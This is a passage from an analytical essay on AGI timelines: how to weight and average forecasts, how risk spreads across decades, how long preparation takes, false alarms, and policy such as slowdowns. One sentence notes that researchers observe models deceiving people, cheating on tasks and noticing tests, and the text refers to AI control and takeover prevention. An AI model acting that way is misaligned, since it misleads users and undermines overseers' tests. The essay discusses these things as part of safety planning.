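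| Forecast | Weight in 2026 | Weight in 2031 | Next 20 years, from 2026 | Next 20 years, from 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero | 25% | 35% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Starting rate (1 in 100) | 25% | 34% | 11% | 10% |
| Broad | 25% | 26% | 65% | 60% |
| Soon | 25% | 6% | 99% | 97% |
| **Total** | | | 44% | 25% |

If she had kept the weights equal, her total would have fallen only from 44% to 42%. Keeping them fixed is inconsistent, as an example from Davidson shows. A button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and Alex thinks the two are equally likely. He must therefore give at least a 50% chance to hearing nothing in the first three presses. But if he never changes his weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. He has then given the same event two different probabilities, and an opponent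 could offer him bets that lose him money whatever happens. He can avoid this by becoming more confident, after each silent press, that the button never makes a sound.

For the same reason, someone who expected AGI by 2030 can't just move the date to 2035 and stay as confident. The soon forecast still gives 97% for the next 20 years, but its supporters have lost most of their credibility, so Dina gives it much less weight in her total.

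The near-zero forecast's 20-year chance instead more than doubles, because the window now reaches into the 2050s, when even this forecast allows some chance of AGI. If there is still no AGI by 2046, the 20-year chance would be 4.5%. So somebody who gives AGI a 0.5% chance in the next 20 years and a 5% chance in the next 40 will stop being a near-zero forecaster in about 2030, even if nothing happens to change their mind.

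In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) describe how the chance of success on the next attempt can rise while the chance of succeeding at all falls. If a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each drawer has a 10% chance of containing it. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is anywhere in the desk has dropped to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen to 17%, because only four drawers are left.

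If current methods have a limited number of years in which to succeed, years of failure could make AGI less likely overall but more likely in the following year. Suppose these methods have a 50% chance of producing AGI in the next ten years, spread evenly, and otherwise will never produce it. The chance for the first year is 5%. After five years of failure, the chance that they will ever succeed has fallen to 33%, but the chance for the following year has risen to 6.7%.

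All of this assumes that Dina learns nothing in those five years except that AGI hasn't arrived, but she will learn a lot more. If AI has met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on most tasks by 2031, that could easily outweigh the effect of five years without AGI, and her total might rise. If benchmark scores have climbed but AI has barely improved at open-ended work, she will have reason to go lower than 25%.

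### Whether averaging lets extreme opinions decide

A sceptic can object that this procedure favours whoever gives the highest probability. Of Dina's 44% for the next 20 years, 25 percentage points come from the soon forecast. A forecast of one in a million would have almost the same effect on the total as a forecast of one in 200, but a forecast of 99% raises it a lot. Supporters of early dates could also raise the total by getting their view counted twice. If Dina listed the AI Futures Project and the head of an AI company as separate views, and gave all five views equal weight, her 44% would become 55%.

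The list should contain ways of thinking about AI rather than individual people, so that the same reasoning isn't counted twice. Two forecasters who rely on the same graphs should share one weight. The risk of double counting is also the best argument against equal weights, which make the answer depend on how somebody drew up the list.

But an extreme opinion can't change the total much unless Dina gives it a lot of weight. A view with 1% of the weight can raise the total by at most one percentage point. She can give practically no weight to a stranger who is certain, because of a dream, that AGI will arrive next Tuesday. The soon forecast gets more weight because its supporters have published their data and methods, and because people with similar views have recently been less surprised by AI than their critics were. If she gives it 5% and divides the remaining 95% equally among the others,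 her 20-year total would be 29%.

The sceptic might prefer an average that treats very low and very high numbers alike, such as converting each probability to odds, raising the odds to the power of their weight, and multiplying the results. With equal weights, this gives 37% for 20 years, not far from Dina's 44%. With 90% of the weight on near-zero, it gives 0.9%, while ordinary averaging gives 6%. So the claim that a near-zero total requires over 99% of the weight depends on the method of averaging, and a sceptic who can defend multiplying odds can stay below 1% with 90% of the weight on near-zero.

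Multiplying odds is hard to defend here, though. It can be a sensible way to summarise forecasters who have all studied the same evidence, but Dina's weights are the probabilities that each view is right. If the soon view has a 3.3% chance of being right, and AGI has a 99% chance of arriving within 20 years if it is, then the total probability of AGI within 20 years must be at least about 3.3%. Multiplying odds also gives extreme opinions more influence. If a single forecaster with 1% of the weight said that AGI was strictly impossible, the combined probability would be zero, even if everyone else was sure that it would arrive next year.

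## What the probabilities imply for preparing now

To work out from her probabilities how concerned to be, Dina also needs to estimate the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe if it arrives in a given decade. Catastrophe here means human extinction or something about as bad. Suppose the chance is 10% for the first decade and falls to 5%, 3% and 2% over the next three because people use the extra time to prepare. These figures are invented, but they show which of her assumptions matter.

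### The danger decade by decade

For each decade, Dina multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance of catastrophe if it does.

| | 2027–36 | 2037–46 | 2047–56 | 2057–66 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives then | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% | |
| Equal weights: arrival | 36.4% | 7.3% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 51% |
| Equal weights: catastrophe | 3.6% | 0.37% | 0.13% | 0.07% | **4.2%** |
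| 90% on near-zero: arrival | 4.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 11% |
| 90% on near-zero: catastrophe | 0.49% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.06% | **0.7%** |

The first decade accounts for 87% of the total risk if every forecast gets equal weight, and 73% if near-zero forecasts get 90% of the weight. Even for a sceptic who does the latter, most of the risk comes early, because about four-fifths of her 0.7% risk comes from the views she thinks are probably wrong.

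Someone who relied only on the near-zero forecast would get a total of 0.14%, or about 1 in 700, with nearly half of it in the 2057–66 decade. That is still far above 1 in 80,000, the level at which a $10 billion programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would pay for itself. So even a convinced sceptic who accepted the 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% figures could support some preparation, though she would have much less reason to hurry.

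### If later arrival is no safer

Delay may not reduce the danger, although *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note from Forethought (2026), gives several reasons to think it would help. More people would be working on safety, they would know more, and progress would probably be slower once AI had automated AI research, which would give institutions longer to react. But today's models learn from human writing, which may make it relatively easy to train them to respect human values. If AGI takes until 2045, companies may build it in a way that lacks this advantage.

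The next table varies the danger. The figure in brackets is the share of the total that comes from the first decade.

| Chance of catastrophe, by decade of arrival | Equal weights | 90% on near-zero | All on near-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 3%, 2% | 4.2% (87%) | 0.7% (73%) | 0.14% (7%) |
| A tenth of that | 0.42% (87%) | 0.07% (73%) | 0.014% (7%) |
| 10% in every decade | 5.1% (71%) | 1.1% (44%) | 0.5% (2%) |
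| 5%, then 10% in every later decade | 3.3% (55%) | 0.9% (28%) | 0.5% (1%) |

Dividing the chance of catastrophe by ten lowers Dina's total more than moving from equal weights to 90% on near-zero does.

The third row also describes what might happen if nobody used the time. The falling percentages in the first row assume that people prepare, so a sceptic can't rely on them while arguing that preparation should wait indefinitely. Using the time well removes less than a fifth of the danger with equal weights, but nearly three-quarters of it for the convinced sceptic, because her forecast leaves more time to prepare.

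### How long preparation takes

Preparation helps only if it is finished before AGI arrives. With Dina's weights, the chance that AGI arrives before preparation is finished rises quickly in the first few years and slowly after that.

| Years until the work pays off | AGI arrives first: equal weights | AGI arrives first: 90% on near-zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 2% |
| 5 | 28% | 4% |
| 10 | 36% | 5% |
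| 20 | 44% | 6% |

In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for people to absorb it. He gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving in that time, so he calculates that the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He had once thought there wasn't time for another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but now thinks he overrated that argument.

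The 80% is too high if early arrival is more dangerous. Dina's equal weights give a five-year project a 72% chance of being ready in time. But arrivals in the first five years account for about two-thirds of her expected harm, so the project can reduce only the remaining third. A slow project therefore has to be much better than a fast one to be worth choosing. Ord partly accounts for this by saying that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best option about half the time.

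Dina can calculate the effect of waiting in the same way. If a safety measure takes five years to prepare and then halves the danger, starting work now lowers her 4.2% by about 0.7 percentage points, while starting in five years lowers it by only 0.3. With 90% of the weight on the near-zero forecast, waiting shrinks the reduction from 0.15 points to 0.09. The convinced sceptic loses only about a twentieth of the benefit by waiting, so she can reasonably hold off and watch how AI develops. But she would have to notice in time if she is wrong, and there may be no clear warning.

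### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng argued that nobody could do useful early work. In the 2015 interview that Karnofsky quoted, from Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said people might be dying of pollution there hundreds of years from now, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Asked about the next 40 years, he replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He repeated the Mars comparison a year later, but told a conference audience that he didn't object to other people forming committees to study the problem, though he didn't want to be on one himself (Fortune, 2016).

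The best-known reply is Russell (2019), *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which argues that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the time needed could not be known in advance. Russell also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because companies are already spending heavily to build more capable AI. He likens this to planning to move everyone to Mars without thinking about what they will breathe.

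Russell is right about lead times, but his asteroid analogy doesn't answer Ng's complaint. Engineers know what an asteroid is and roughly how to deflect one, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so some technical work from that period was bound to be about the wrong kind of system. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that safety research becomes more relevant as AGI gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right techniques.

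Other kinds of work depend much less on the technology. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what he meant by it. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. If Dafoe had waited for ChatGPT, and the field had taken as long to grow, it would have reached this size in the early 2030s. (Ord's examples are all of projects that succeeded. Plenty of slow projects come to nothing.)

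Whether or not Ng's argument was sound in 2015, it is weaker now. Researchers can observe models deceiving people, cheating on tasks or noticing that they are being tested, and can try out remedies. AGI may need a different design, and these remedies may not carry over to it, but that is a reason to choose the work carefully rather than postpone it.

### Planning for an early date and a late one

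Ord mainly advises hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this. He is less sure that people who already work on AI risk full time do too little. They hedge heavily, and some may have gone further and planned only for an early date.

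A late arrival would happen in a very different world, which is a reason not to bet everything on an early one. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, today's leading companies may have failed after a bubble burst, and unemployment may be in double digits. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. He therefore recommends relying less on plans that need particular people or companies to stay in charge, and spending less time on the daily news about who is ahead.

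He also wants more work whose impact grows over time. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and he reckons they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Building research fields and organisations and training students can have the same kind of growing impact, but only if the work starts years before the results are needed.

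### Whether effort counts for more if AGI comes early

The forum discussion of Ord's essay included the opposite advice, that most people should concentrate on early arrival because their work would have more leverage, meaning that the same effort would make more difference if AGI came soon. The newsletter Multiplier credits the main arguments for this to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each person's work will matter more. Early arrival is also easier to plan for, since we probably know which companies will build AGI, what methods they will use, and which politicians will be in office.

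Multiplier shows how much this can matter by comparing starting a policy job in January 2027 with first spending two years on a master's degree. Suppose the degree makes each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and has no effect after that. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would have equal impact, because five years at 1.4 times the impact equal seven ordinary years.

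Because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, Multiplier spreads the importance of the decisions that will shape AI over several periods. Greenblatt puts roughly 15% of it before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. The final 40% is the same whether someone chooses the job or the degree, so only the years up to 2036 affect the comparison. Over those years, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, which makes the degree slightly better. But if work done before 2029 counts three times as much, the job scores 90 and the degree still scores 63.

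The degree is the worse choice once early work counts for more than 1.2 times as much as later work. The factor of three came from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey, and Multiplier says the factor could be totally wrong. The argument therefore supports leaning towards early action, but its estimate of the size of the effect deserves little confidence.

Forethought's research note says the case for early leverage leaves out some benefits of a later date. People concerned about AI would have more time to build up money, staff and understanding. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it between two and six times as large. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is a good one. The note gives two estimates, 29% and 54%, of how much more valuable that future would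 be if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027. On those estimates, work on the 2027 case would deserve priority only if it reduced the risk by that much more than work on the 2035 case.

The note acknowledges that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead. Its practical conclusion is more useful than its numbers. Experienced researchers and officials who can start today probably have the most leverage if AGI comes early, but there are few good ways to spend tens of billions of dollars before 2028, so donors should give more thought to the mid-2030s. The two sides mostly agree about the experienced researchers and officials, and their disagreement is largely about everyone else.

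A campaigner for pausing AI development has argued that focusing on dates is a distraction. She has seen people drop good projects that would peak in 2029 for worse ones that finish sooner, as though nothing after their median date for AGI mattered. The tables above show why this is a mistake. She also thinks a strong plan shouldn't depend on timelines, but that is true only of plans that need few resources or help whenever AGI arrives. The case for a pause depends on how much danger it would postpone.

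### When the alarm is early

People who warn about AGI may lose their audience if nothing happens, and this began to happen in 2025. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that the 20 AI safety workers interviewed were frustrated by this but no less committed. Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner said that even if AGI were only possible within 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it.

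One disappointing product was poor evidence about AGI, and forecasts moved earlier again within months. But Krishnan's reaction shows how readily an official can treat a missed date as disproving the whole concern.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that the warnings did further harm by giving AI companies free publicity, making them rich and persuading the American government that language models were vital to national survival. He thinks this sped up the race that the warnings were meant to slow. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, since the companies also had products that hundreds of millions of people used. Marcus does favour preparation, and writes that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot" of time.

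Research on natural disasters gives mixed evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that residents of the Southeast had little idea how often their local warnings were false, and the true rate didn't predict whether they said they took shelter. Deaths are a more objective measure than self-reports, so the first result deserves more weight, though areas may differ in ways the study couldn't adjust for.

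How people phrase a warning seems to matter too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* says that the public stops responding to alerts mainly when it hears each one as a yes-or-no prediction. Officials can avoid some of this loss of response by describing a raised level of risk, as fire services do. The same study notes that a 1976 evacuation in the Caribbean was later judged justified even though the feared eruption never came, while failures to warn elsewhere brought lasting criticism.

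This supports Ord's advice against naming a single year. He expects some people to dismiss the subject when 2027 passes, because so many news reports treated the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. He has suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Reaching 2030 without advanced AI would not prove that statement wrong.

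Another way to limit the damage is to decide in advance what would change one's mind. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in 2025, proposed that people worried about doom should seriously reconsider their focus if the situation in 2028 still felt much as it did in 2025. If 2028 ends without AGI, Dina should cut the weight she gives her "soon" forecast from 25% to about 15%, which is no reason to stop preparing.

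### What delay would cost

A false alarm can also do harm if it leads people to hold back useful technology. Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because they would stop ageing. Launching it immediately with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

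(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch, since in one case the work is soon done and in the other it isn't worth waiting for.

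Dina can try this on her own numbers. If AGI arrives now with a 10% risk, 90% of people survive to benefit. If it arrives in ten years with a 5% risk, about 7.5% of people alive today will have died of other causes, and 95% of the rest will survive, leaving about 88% of the original group. On these assumptions, a ten-year delay is slightly worse for people alive today. If the early risk were 20%, delay would be clearly better.

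The calculation leaves out future generations, as Bostrom says. Including them changes the answer completely, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a ten-year delay would harm them very little. The calculation also assumes that AGI would end ageing soon after it arrived. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom is right that a pause has downsides, and a reader who cares mainly about people alive today needs an answer to his argument.

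Advanced AI might also protect humanity from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, though this rests on a guess that it would take 50 years to bring the risk down from 50% to almost nothing. Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural threats add about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, and nuclear war about 0.001, which is far too little to justify hurrying AI development. The main exception is new technology such as synthetic biology, which could let small groups cause enormous harm before AI was available to help stop them. A pause could also backfire if chips kept piling up, because AI's abilities could then jump suddenly when the pause ended.

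Most preparation doesn't have these downsides, because it doesn't delay anything. Testing models or training safety researchers takes money and talent, but it doesn't make anyone wait longer for a cure.

### Measures for any date, and measures for a near one

People who disagree about almost everything else have agreed on a list of such measures. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues joined Narayanan and Kapoor to set out what they would all support. The list includes:

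- research on alignment, and on ways to control AI that would work even if alignment failed
- independent audits, and a duty on leading companies to disclose their safety measures
- protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers
- technical experts in government who can follow what AI companies are doing
- keeping current AI away from autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions
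- watching for rapid improvement that a company keeps secret

Both sides would fund alignment, but Kokotajlo's side puts more weight on it because they expect other controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people. Someone who confidently forecasts a near-zero probability could still accept most of the list, since audits and whistleblower protection also help against fraud, cyberattacks and other harms from existing AI.

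Some choices do depend on when AGI arrives. Forethought's research note points out that detailed safety plans using today's techniques are most valuable if AGI comes soon. Reaching out to school pupils, backing candidates for junior offices and building AI safety research in China make more sense if there are ten or twenty years to go. These choices are mostly about how to divide effort, and a large enough group can pursue all of these projects at once.

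The value of a slowdown depends much more on when AI would otherwise arrive. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement among the major powers, with each able to check that the others were complying. If this worked perfectly, every arrival in Dina's first decade would move to around 2040. Assuming the risk of catastrophe from those arrivals fell from 10% to 5%, the delay would lower her total by 1.8 percentage points with equal weights, by 0.25 points with 90% of the weight on near-zero, and by 0.005 points for the convinced sceptic. It would not lower her total at all if later arrival is no safer.

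The benefit of a slowdown thus varies more than three-hundredfold with the forecast, while much of the burden, in diplomacy, inspections and lost products, would be similar in every case. The less demanding first step is to develop ways for countries to verify a slowdown before agreeing to one. That work may take years, and governments that haven't done it won't be able to slow down together if they later decide the evidence justifies it.
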